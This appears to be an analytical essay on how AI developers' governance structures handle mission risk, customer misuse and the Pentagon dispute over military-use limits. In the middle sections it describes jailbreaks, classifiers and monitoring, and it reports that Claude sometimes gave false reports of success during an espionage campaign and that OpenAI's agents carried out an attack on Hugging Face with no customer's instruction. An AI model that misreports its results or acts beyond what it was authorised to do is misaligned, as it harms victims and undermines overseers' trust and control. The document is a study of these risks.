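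One objection is that guardians will not act when it matters if investors can dismiss them. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the clause makes guardians more likely to do too little. But they expect investors to leave guardians alone when humanity is at risk, either because they do not want a catastrophe or because they fear public criticism and government intervention.

This works only if investors can recognise the danger. Suppose Anthropic's directors held back a model for a year because of worrying but inconclusive test results, and the share price fell by a quarter. At a valuation of $2 trillion, investors would lose $500 billion. Many of them might accept that if the danger were obvious, but then an ordinary board would probably have held the model back too. Guardians are most useful when the evidence is ambiguous, which is also when investors are most likely to think them unreasonable.

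Individual investors may also feel little responsibility for the result, like the small stockholders in Hart and Zingales's takeover example.

How well the clause works therefore depends on the size of the majority it requires and on who owns the stock. A high threshold lets a cautious minority protect the guardians from dismissal for all but very unpopular decisions. But Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's stock, so it could have met any threshold on its own. An override clause would have let it dismiss the directors at will, making its promise of an independent board almost worthless.

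Fried and Reiter mostly judge these structures by the risk to investors. They say they do not know whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI whom investors cannot remove. Someone who fears catastrophe more than a boardroom crisis could accept all their evidence and still prefer guardians without an override clause.

### What the founder share changes

Fried and Reiter published their paper in May 2026, before Anthropic added the founder share. They noted that founders who cared about the mission could make the override clause harder for other investors to use. Each of the seven founders then owned slightly less than 2% of the company. Fried and Reiter expected new funding or a listing to dilute those stakes, making the clause easier to use.

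Instead, the listing came with a share that keeps 50.1% of the general vote no matter how much stock Anthropic issues. Accounts of the current override terms differ, but according to the most recent ones, an override requires the founders' agreement. If those accounts are right, outside investors can no longer remove the trustees on their own. For those investors, Anthropic now looks more like OpenAI than it did in Fried and Reiter's comparison.

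The founders may still be able to remove the trustees with help from employees or other stockholders, which preserves some of the protection against reckless trustees. The founders own about a tenth of the company and would lose billions of dollars in a crisis like OpenAI's, so they have a reason to act.

But it makes the objection about timid guardians more serious. Fried and Reiter imagined investors restraining the trustees, but now the restraint comes partly from the executives the trustees are supposed to oversee. If the directors chosen by the trust dismissed Dario Amodei, he would have a vote on how to use the founder share, and his sister and five long-standing colleagues would have the other votes. Altman had no vote he could use to fight his dismissal in 2023. Trustees who foresee that Amodei could fight his may never let a dispute get that far.

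The founder share therefore weakens Fried and Reiter's reason for reassuring investors about Anthropic. But it makes the trustees more dependent on the founders' goodwill as well as less answerable to the stock market, so it does not make trustee overreach the main worry.

### How much two failures prove

Two failures among three companies are very weak evidence of how often guardians fail. Even if the three were a random sample of similar companies, the result would fit a true failure rate anywhere between about 9% and 99%, at the usual 95% confidence level. They are not a random sample, and an ice cream brand inside a conglomerate has little in common with a frontier developer.

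The record looks less bad when measured in years. By late 2026 the three companies had operated with guardians for a combined total of roughly 36 years, with two major breakdowns. Fried replies that a governance structure has to work for decades, under people its designers never met. That is fair, and Ben & Jerry's is a good example, since its first 20 years with a guardian gave little warning of what followed. But the same standard applies to ordinary boards and controlling founders, who also make disastrous decisions, and Fried and Reiter do not compare how often each arrangement fails.

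The failed dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 may also show only that OpenAI's board prepared badly. The board gave Microsoft almost no notice, offered the public one vague sentence of explanation, and chose an interim chief executive who soon sided with Altman. One of the directors who had dismissed Altman changed his mind within three days. A board that had found a willing successor and published its evidence might have kept enough staff to survive.

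Better preparation would also have been risky, because warning Microsoft or senior managers would have given Altman's allies time to organise. Even a careful explanation might not have persuaded employees who stood to lose a lot of money. The directors' mistakes made defeat more likely, but one case is not enough to show whether a competent board would have won.

Fried and Reiter could reply that people who answer to nobody are likely to prepare poorly. Ben & Jerry's directors had a year between their first resolution and their announcement, but still misjudged how easily Unilever could undo their decision. Yet companies can address this weakness without letting investors dismiss the guardians. They can choose guardians with experience of running large organisations, give them their own staff and lawyers, and have them plan in advance for the dismissal of a chief executive.

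## The case that company structure does not govern what customers do

Even guardians with secure seats and good judgement have direct authority only over their own company. Someone who uses a model to defraud pensioners has no seat on the developer's board and owes nothing to its mission. The argument runs as follows:

1. A charter binds a company's directors. It places no duties on customers.
2. A general-purpose model serves good and bad ends alike. If it can find a flaw in a hospital's computer system for the staff who will repair it, it can find the same flaw for a thief.
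3. The developer cannot see every use of its model. It also cannot always judge the uses it does see, because an honest person and a criminal may type the same request.
4. A developer's mission can therefore be sincere, and its directors faithful to it, while some customers do serious harm with its models.

Anthropic accepts the second premise. Its prospectus, quoted by Hindustan Times, warns that AI "can be misused by those who wish to do harm", and gives cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples. The New Republic comes close to making the whole argument. It grants that Anthropic is trying to reduce the risks from its product, but objects that the company's trust is "not expected to intervene in the day-to-day running of the company". The magazine calls for federal rules instead, including liability for malign uses of models, although its main concern is harm to users.

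It follows from the premises that a good charter cannot guarantee good use, but not that the charter makes no difference. A company cannot control what customers do with its model, but it still decides which capabilities to restrict, much as a pharmacist decides which drugs to keep behind the counter.

### What directors can decide

Defenders of mission-bound companies can reply that directors make the same kind of decision as the pharmacist. They approve the usage policy, the safeguards and how the company releases each model, or they appoint the executives who do. If a new safeguard would block more dangerous requests but annoy paying customers, a board that cares about the mission has more reason to accept it than one that cares only about sales. How much this reduces misuse depends on how well the available controls work.

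The usage policy binds customers through contracts. Anthropic's terms for schools, for example, let the company end access at any time if it believes there is misuse, without first proving it in court. Such terms work well on universities and banks, which have reputations to protect and legal departments that read contracts, but they do little to deter a fraudster who signs up under a false name. Even with an honest customer, the developer has to learn about a breach before it can act, and a government may refuse the terms altogether.

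Refusal training builds some of the policy into the model. During training, the developer gives the model many harmful requests and rewards it for declining them, and also includes similar but harmless requests that it should answer. The model then tends to refuse harmful requests wherever it runs, even if nobody is watching the account. But its response depends mostly on the text it receives. A question about why people fall for fake bank emails could come from a bank's training department or from a criminal, and if the model refuses both, the developer will lose the bank's business.

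Some users also find "jailbreaks", which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic uses internal and external "red teams" to try to find jailbreaks before attackers do, but these teams cannot show that they have found every weakness.

Classifiers are separate AI systems that read requests and answers and estimate how likely they are to involve something forbidden, such as biological weapons. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the answer. Lowering the threshold blocks more of the dangerous answers but also more of the harmless ones.

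Classifiers also use computing power, because a second model has to read the conversation. When Anthropic's researchers tested an early version in 2025, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, but running the model took 23.7% more computing power, and the model refused slightly more ordinary requests. A company short of chips could use that capacity to serve more customers, so whether it runs classifiers depends partly on its board's willingness to give up revenue.

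Account monitoring can catch misuse that no single request reveals. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. They wanted to train their own models on the answers, which is called distillation. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Accuses 3 Chinese Companies Of Mass AI Data Harvesting*, Anthropic noticed that many accounts shared payment methods and were active at coordinated times. The average account had fewer than 700 exchanges, a number that would not look strange by itself.

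Monitoring works only after misuse has begun, and the developer needs enough activity to see a pattern. Someone who needs only one dangerous answer may never generate that much activity.

### Why rare misuse is hard to catch

Even a very accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people when almost everyone it checks is innocent. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and one in a million is malicious. Suppose the developer's detector catches 99% of malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. These rates are invented.

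| | Malicious users | Honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,200 | About 1.2 billion |
| Flagged | 1,188 | About 1.2 million |
| Missed or correctly left alone | 12 | Almost 1.2 billion |

The detector misses only 12 malicious users, but about one in every thousand accounts it flags is malicious. The developer could ban every flagged account, but that would punish more than a million innocent people. Having staff review each account for ten minutes would take 200,000 hours a week, the work of about 5,000 full-time employees.

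A second automatic check would help. Suppose it clears 99% of the honest accounts but also 5% of the malicious ones. Staff would then have about 13,000 accounts to review, which needs only about 55 people, but 71 malicious users would escape instead of 12. A board can influence the choice between these outcomes by setting the budget for reviewers.

The harm depends on what the people who escape detection do, as well as how many of them there are. Twelve petty fraudsters might cost their victims a few thousand dollars each, while one person who gets real help with a biological weapon could kill a great many people. Those who escape are also unlikely to be a random sample, since skilled attackers put more effort into avoiding detection.

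A false alarm rate of 0.1% is plausible. In October 2026 Anthropic claimed a lower rate for its safeguards against distillation, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks, says Anthropic* (2026). Sacra estimates that Anthropic has about 40 million smaller customers. They bring in about a quarter of its revenue, or roughly $230 each a year. One check with a 0.1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 40,000 of them. If Anthropic banned them all, it would lose about $9 million a year, which is a trivial sum for the company. Strictness toward small accounts therefore harms innocent customers more than it harms Anthropic.

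### Deciding who gets access

Developers can reduce the detection problem by limiting who gets access. Identity checks make it harder for someone to return under a new name after a ban. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, an article in the Russian trade press, reports that Anthropic tightened its user checks in August and September 2026 and that owners of Russian accounts faced mass blocking in October.

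Checks like these do not stop everyone. Middlemen sell access to Claude and constantly look for replacements for blocked accounts, according to Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026). Even a genuine passport does not show what its owner intends to do.

A stricter option is to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from the general public. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "critical" for hacking and said it would limit the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported. Anthropic also runs "trusted access" programmes, which let a security firm use a powerful model to find and repair flaws without Anthropic offering the same help to everyone.

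Restricting access to a dangerous capability greatly reduces the number of false alarms. If 10,000 approved users have the capability instead of 1.2 billion, a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces ten false alarms, and staff could investigate each one in an afternoon. The weak points are the people who approve applications and the approved users, who could misuse their accounts or lose control of them. Restricting access also works only if the developer can separate the dangerous skill from the useful ones. Finding flaws in software is part of ordinary programming, so a model that is good at one will tend to be good at the other.

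Selling through other companies makes control even harder. Nearly half of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through cloud services, mainly Amazon's and Google's. The cloud company manages these customers' accounts and may know much more than the developer about who they are. Amazon has told users of its Bedrock service that model developers do not see their requests or the answers. This reassures a hospital with confidential records but prevents the developer from looking for abuse. The developer has to rely on the model's training, any classifiers built into the service and the reseller's monitoring.

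A similar gap appears when a customer builds its own product on a model. The developer may see requests from one large company without knowing which of that company's million users typed them.

Developers lose control of an open-weight model once they release it, because they have no accounts to monitor or close. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can publish a safer version but cannot recall the copies people already have. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer will rarely know when someone breaks it.

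For an open-weight model, the decision to publish is almost the only one that matters. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025. Before the release, it trained a copy to be dangerous and concluded that even this version stayed below its "high" level of risk. The company alone decided whether to run that test and how to act on the result. Governance has the most influence over misuse at the point of release, because that single decision determines what every later user can do.

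Distillation can also put a closed model's abilities beyond its developer's control. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that distilled copies would lack safeguards and that people could use them to develop weapons or commit cybercrime. Anthropic later said that Z.ai, another Chinese company, had tried to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making distillation sound dangerous, because distillation also helps rivals catch up cheaply. The safety concern is still reasonable, particularly when the company that makes a copy publishes the copy's parameters.

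### How the safeguards perform in independent tests

Outside tests show that safeguards fail and that some developers' safeguards are much better than others'. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested whether ten chatbots would help users plan violent attacks. According to The New Republic, only two consistently refused, and only Claude actively tried to dissuade the supposed attackers.

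The very different responses to the same kind of request are evidence that developers have some control over misuse. They are much weaker evidence that Anthropic's legal structure helps prevent it. The result might have more to do with the company's researchers than with who elects its directors, and a profit-seeking company might train its chatbot just as carefully to avoid a scandal.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests safeguards against more skilled attackers. In December 2025 it reported that its experts had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system they had tested. But these jailbreaks were getting harder to find. For two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours.

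If getting past a model's safeguards takes seven hours of expert work, that would deter most people acting on impulse, though it would hardly slow down a government intelligence service. Better safeguards therefore reduce the number of people who can misuse a model, even if never to zero, so a board that pays for them is doing something useful.

### Misuse that developers have found

In the best-known case, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a well-resourced group, which it believed had Chinese state sponsorship, had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for espionage. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, although its reports of success were sometimes false.

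Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them and warned the organisations affected. It already had its trust, its public benefit purpose and a usage policy that forbade such attacks, but these did not keep the attackers from starting. Its monitoring staff stopped them, though too late for some of the victims. Both sides of the argument can use the case, because the company's willingness to employ investigators limited the damage even though its charter did not bind the attackers.

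OpenAI's most recent cases, described in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), are one Russian and one Iranian influence campaign. The Russian operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators also claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about a divisive Ukrainian nationalist. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that one such event did take place, and that a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to news of it by suggesting an entry ban on the nationalist's admirers.

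OpenAI rated the operation at level five, the second-highest level on researchers' impact scale. OpenAI had not previously disrupted an operation rated that high, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and made only some of their fake material with AI. Those reports helped OpenAI understand the operation. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told KJZZ, "In this case it helped get them caught". If ChatGPT had refused to write the reports, the events in Peru would probably still have happened, so not all of the campaign's effects should be counted as harm done by the model. The operators also claimed credit for things they had not done, and OpenAI could not confirm everything in the reports.

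The Iranian operators used the model more directly, to polish articles under the names of seven invented journalists and pitch them to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles, published by about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. It thought the campaign looked like the work of a commercial contractor but could not identify who was behind it. The disclosure came more than a year after the first article, which suggests that misuse can last a long time when each request looks like normal editing.

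OpenAI published two smaller cases in August 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes accounts linked to scam operations in Poipet, Cambodia, whose users ran romance, fake investment and fake police scams. OpenAI banned the accounts and blocked new registrations. Paganini's (2026) *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that later that month the company banned Russian accounts that had used AI-written posts and an invented "sovereignty" index to spread pro-Russian messages.

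These cases do not show how common misuse is, because developers publish only what they find and choose to disclose. OpenAI, for example, did not say how many accounts the October campaigns used. A company with better monitoring may look worse because it has more to report. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face should not be counted as customer misuse, because OpenAI's agents carried it out without any customer's instruction.

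### What enforcement costs

Profit pressure can affect customer misuse through the budget for safeguards. Banning an account ends its revenue, and running a classifier uses chips that could serve other customers. According to The New Republic, Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A board under pressure for growth has a reason to keep enforcement light, even if it doesn't approve of misuse.

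Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that customers it identified as breaking its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its sales between January and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion in total revenue. Anthropic records revenue as it provides the service, so it counts a customer's payments until it cuts the customer off.

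The same customers inflate run-rate revenue, which investors watch closely. This figure projects a company's recent sales over a full year. Legal 500 notes that Anthropic's version includes revenue from customers who violate the usage policy and later lose access. If a customer pays $1 million in a month and Anthropic bans it the next, a projection from the first month alone would include $12 million that Anthropic will never receive.

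EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) explains that the 5% to 7% estimate covers violations of either the usage policies or the commercial terms, so it is not the share of revenue that comes from criminals. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, it probably includes rival AI developers that trained on Claude's answers, and Sostav adds unauthorised resale and use from countries where Claude is not available. A programmer in Moscow who buys access to Claude through a middleman to work on a shopping website therefore counts towards the total. Because the estimate measures spending rather than harm, a hacking group that spends $200 on a devastating attack barely affects it.

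Even so, the sums are large enough to tempt a company. If the same share applied to the third quarter, rule-breaking customers paid Anthropic between about $850 million and $1.2 billion, in a quarter with an operating loss of $567 million. Without that revenue, the loss would have more than doubled, before counting any savings on computing. Those savings could be considerable, since Anthropic was paying high prices for extra capacity that quarter, and a ban also costs a company less when another customer is waiting to use the same chips.

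Anthropic expanded its enforcement in August and September, just before offering shares to the public, and warned that the expansion could reduce revenue growth. That counts against the simplest version of the profit-pressure argument, in which a company about to sell stock avoids anything that might slow its sales. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic is willing to give up for safety, because the company wants to sound normal.

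But some of this enforcement also protects Anthropic's business. Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, and said it had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers could extract by 90% to 99%. A company devoted entirely to profit would have done the same, since distillers were helping its competitors. Anthropic described these protections as "roughly as robust" as those that keep Claude from helping to build biological weapons. That comparison is reassuring about the biological safeguards, but investors have a more direct reason to pay for protection against copying.

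A better test of the mission is misuse that harms outsiders and earns the company substantial revenue. Investors can learn from the prospectus how misuse could lose them money, but the public has no comparable account of how it harms everyone else. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" on the harm its products do to other people. On misuse, it could include how long banned customers had been breaking the rules, how much they paid in that time and whom they harmed. Directors would need the same information to decide whether the company was spending enough on safeguards.

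## The Pentagon dispute over limits on military use

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. The department has unusual power over its suppliers because it can stop buying from a company and also tell defence contractors to stop using that company's products in their work for the department.

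### The contract and the two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail the dispute that followed.

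Anthropic had already loosened its usual rules for the department, which could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The two prohibitions had applied from the start and were in force when the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

But the limits were purely contractual. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see the department's prompts, or change or switch off a model already running on the department's systems. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. If an official had used Claude to track American protesters, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

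### The demand and the refusal

In autumn 2025 the department was discussing a new deployment of Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, and told Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. The dispute then escalated quickly:

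- **24 February:** Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.
- **26 February:** Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.
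- **27 February:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.
- **5 March:** The department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

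On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, signed the memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Negotiations continued, and on 4 March he emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### The department's case

The department's main argument is that a software company should not decide which lawful operations the military can carry out. In its view, voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but none of them chose Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". If suppliers could set such limits, a commander who relied on ten of them might have to follow ten private sets of rules, none passed by Congress.

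A supplier's veto could also get people killed. Suppose a hundred drones attack a warship whose targeting software relies on Claude. The crew would have no time to ask whether shooting them down counts as "lethal autonomous warfare". Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception. Answering such calls would make a company part of the chain of command, even if its intentions were good.

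The department's case is stronger in principle than on the evidence. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a potential operation would violate its terms. But the only refusals Lin discusses were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem once it knew. She also found it undisputed that, before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude that one of its executives had reportedly questioned.

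The concern about training is harder to dismiss. Anthropic shapes how a model behaves before delivering it, and the department cannot tell from a model's parameters what it will refuse. It can only test the model, and the tests may not cover what happens in a war. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. However, the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so the concern applies to every developer.

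### Anthropic's case

Anthropic had a different reason for each restriction. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. Amodei told Michael that the limits were based on knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's operations. Similarly, an engine maker might refuse to certify an engine above a certain altitude.

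Anthropic argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. An agency might lawfully obtain a million people's location records, purchases and public posts but have too few analysts to combine them into a profile of each person. AI might let it build those profiles, something the people who wrote the laws assumed was impossible. A promise to obey the law therefore offers little protection against such profiling.

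The department can reply that Congress, not a company, should update the law. That would be a good answer if Anthropic were trying to stop the government, but it was only declining to take part. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth told him that the department had many to choose from. A supplier that is easy to replace has little veto power, which weakens the department's complaint but also limits how much Anthropic's refusal could prevent.

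### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the laws define "supply chain risk" differently. The courts also disagreed about why the department had acted.

| | District court, California, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, D.C., 25 September |
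|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk under the law? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why did the department act? | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did skipping required procedures matter? | Yes | No, the error was harmless |
| Result | Struck down the designation and the wider bans | Upheld Anthropic's exclusion from the department's supply chain |

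Lin relied heavily on the department's own words. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had also threatened to treat the company as essential to national security, which makes little sense if he believed it might sabotage its own model.

The appeals court ruled two to one for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and within its contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions",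 according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority's reasoning creates a problem for any developer that wants its limits to work. Compliance with a limit that exists only in a contract is almost impossible to check on a classified system. Training the model to refuse would enforce the limit without outside monitoring, but the court accepted such training as grounds for excluding the supplier. Even Lin's ruling protects Anthropic only from punishment. She wrote that the department was free to choose another AI supplier, so neither court required the department to accept the restrictions.

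Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

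So in late November the department could still exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but Lin's injunction continued to block the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. Michael was still defending the label on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's listing. In a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic did not allow "battlefield management applications" or weapons development. These restrictions are much broader than the two Lin describes.

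### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on 27 February, hours after the break with Anthropic. By OpenAI's account, the contract let the department use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it too opposed mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract restricted the weapons use only where law or department policy already required human control. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI said it had added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

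The two companies' principles sound similar, but their contracts would work differently. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare applied even if the law allowed it. Under OpenAI's wording, the department could use a model in an autonomous weapon if no law or policy required a human to be in control. Breaking the law would still breach the contract, which could give OpenAI grounds to leave. But the government would mostly decide where the limit lies, which is what the department had wanted from Anthropic.

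OpenAI relied more on technical controls. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety systems and have engineers with security clearances work with the department. Cloud-only access makes it harder to put a model inside a drone that has to work without a connection. It could also let OpenAI detect misuse that Anthropic had no way to see on Claude Gov. The effectiveness of these controls depends on what the engineers can see and whether they can stop misuse, and outsiders cannot check either on a classified system. An engineer who found a violation might not be able to report it publicly.

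Lin's ruling describes a leaked internal message in which Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". OpenAI had just won a customer from Anthropic, so his opinion is not neutral. But some employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic, in briefs they filed in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

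Under Hegseth's January order, any other developer that signs a new contract with the department should face the same "any lawful use" wording. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June the department was testing models from OpenAI, xAI and Google as replacements for Claude on classified systems. In 2025, Google had dropped its pledge against weapons work.

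### Whether Anthropic's structure played a part

Lin's account of the negotiations names two people on Anthropic's side, Amodei and Sarah Heck, the head of policy. It describes no board vote or intervention by the trustees, who elect directors but do not approve contracts. The board and trustees may well have discussed the ultimatum in private, but there is no documented sign that either body made the decision or strengthened Amodei's resolve.

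Anthropic did cite its mission, arguing that removing the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Its status as a public benefit corporation made it easier to give that reason openly, though an ordinary company could also have refused by citing the risk of a surveillance scandal.

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, with a stricter rule for safety decisions, yet it signed within hours. The two companies' different answers to the Pentagon suggest that their leaders' views mattered more than their legal form.

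### What the refusal cost

The $200 million agreement equalled about four days of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, which was roughly $4.7 billion, judging by its later filings. The bigger danger was that other customers would leave. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $3 billion, for example, would have equalled about 9% of its revenue from January to September.

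Much of that loss may never have happened, because Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, less than a month after Hegseth announced them. By then, one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic about their worries. Investors also raised concerns. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera and Reuters, reports Anthropic's own estimate that it lost billions of dollars in business.

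The refusal did not ruin Anthropic, which went on to raise $81.3 billion in its public offering, but Amodei could not have known that in February. Hegseth had told him what the punishment would be, and Anthropic kept its limits despite this serious commercial threat. That is good evidence that developers do not always give way to powerful customers. The evidence would be stronger if the department had been one of Anthropic's largest customers.

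### Whether the use stopped

The military kept using Claude for months. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that Claude supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. This use did not necessarily break Anthropic's terms, which allowed much military work. The department planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, and Michael said in November that it was not using Claude for "war activities".

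According to news reports in Lin's record, however, other parts of the government began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model around April, including NASA and the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Department of Defense. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was a "separate national security moment" because it could find and repair security flaws. The department was apparently more willing to work with a supposed supply chain risk when it had no equally good substitute.

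The Pentagon did have substitutes for Anthropic's models in ordinary military work. There is no public evidence that it has used any company's model for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous killing, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's refusal prevented either. If the Pentagon wanted to do either lawfully, it could now ask suppliers whose terms leave more of that decision to the government. Anthropic kept its own models out of the two uses but lost whatever influence it had over how the Pentagon uses AI in war.

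## Whether anyone can enforce the mission

Anthropic's leaders kept their two limits on military use by choice. If they had given way for revenue, very few people could have sued them for neglecting the mission, and those few would probably have lost. Stockholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), and state attorneys general can sue a charity, but members of the public can do neither.

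### Who can sue a public benefit corporation

Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, only stockholders who own at least 2% of a PBC's shares, alone or together, can sue over how its directors balance profit against other interests. If the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%.

Anthropic's listing therefore made it much easier for its stockholders to sue. Together, they need to own only $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price of $83, so 241 people with 100 shares each could sue. Many of Anthropic's employees probably own enough to sue alone. Without the lower threshold for listed companies, plaintiffs would need 2% of Anthropic's roughly 17 billion shares, a stake worth about $28 billion. OpenAI is still private, so its stockholders need 2%, which was worth about $17 billion at its May 2026 valuation.

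Even so, the low threshold is unlikely to lead to many suits, because investors usually gain when a board favours profit over the mission. Suppose Anthropic released a model two months early and its share price rose by 5%. Someone with $2 million of stock would have made $100,000, and would have to pay lawyers to challenge the decision. A campaign group might sue anyway, but it would generally need to have bought shares beforehand, because Delaware normally requires people who sue on a company's behalf to have owned stock when the decision was made.

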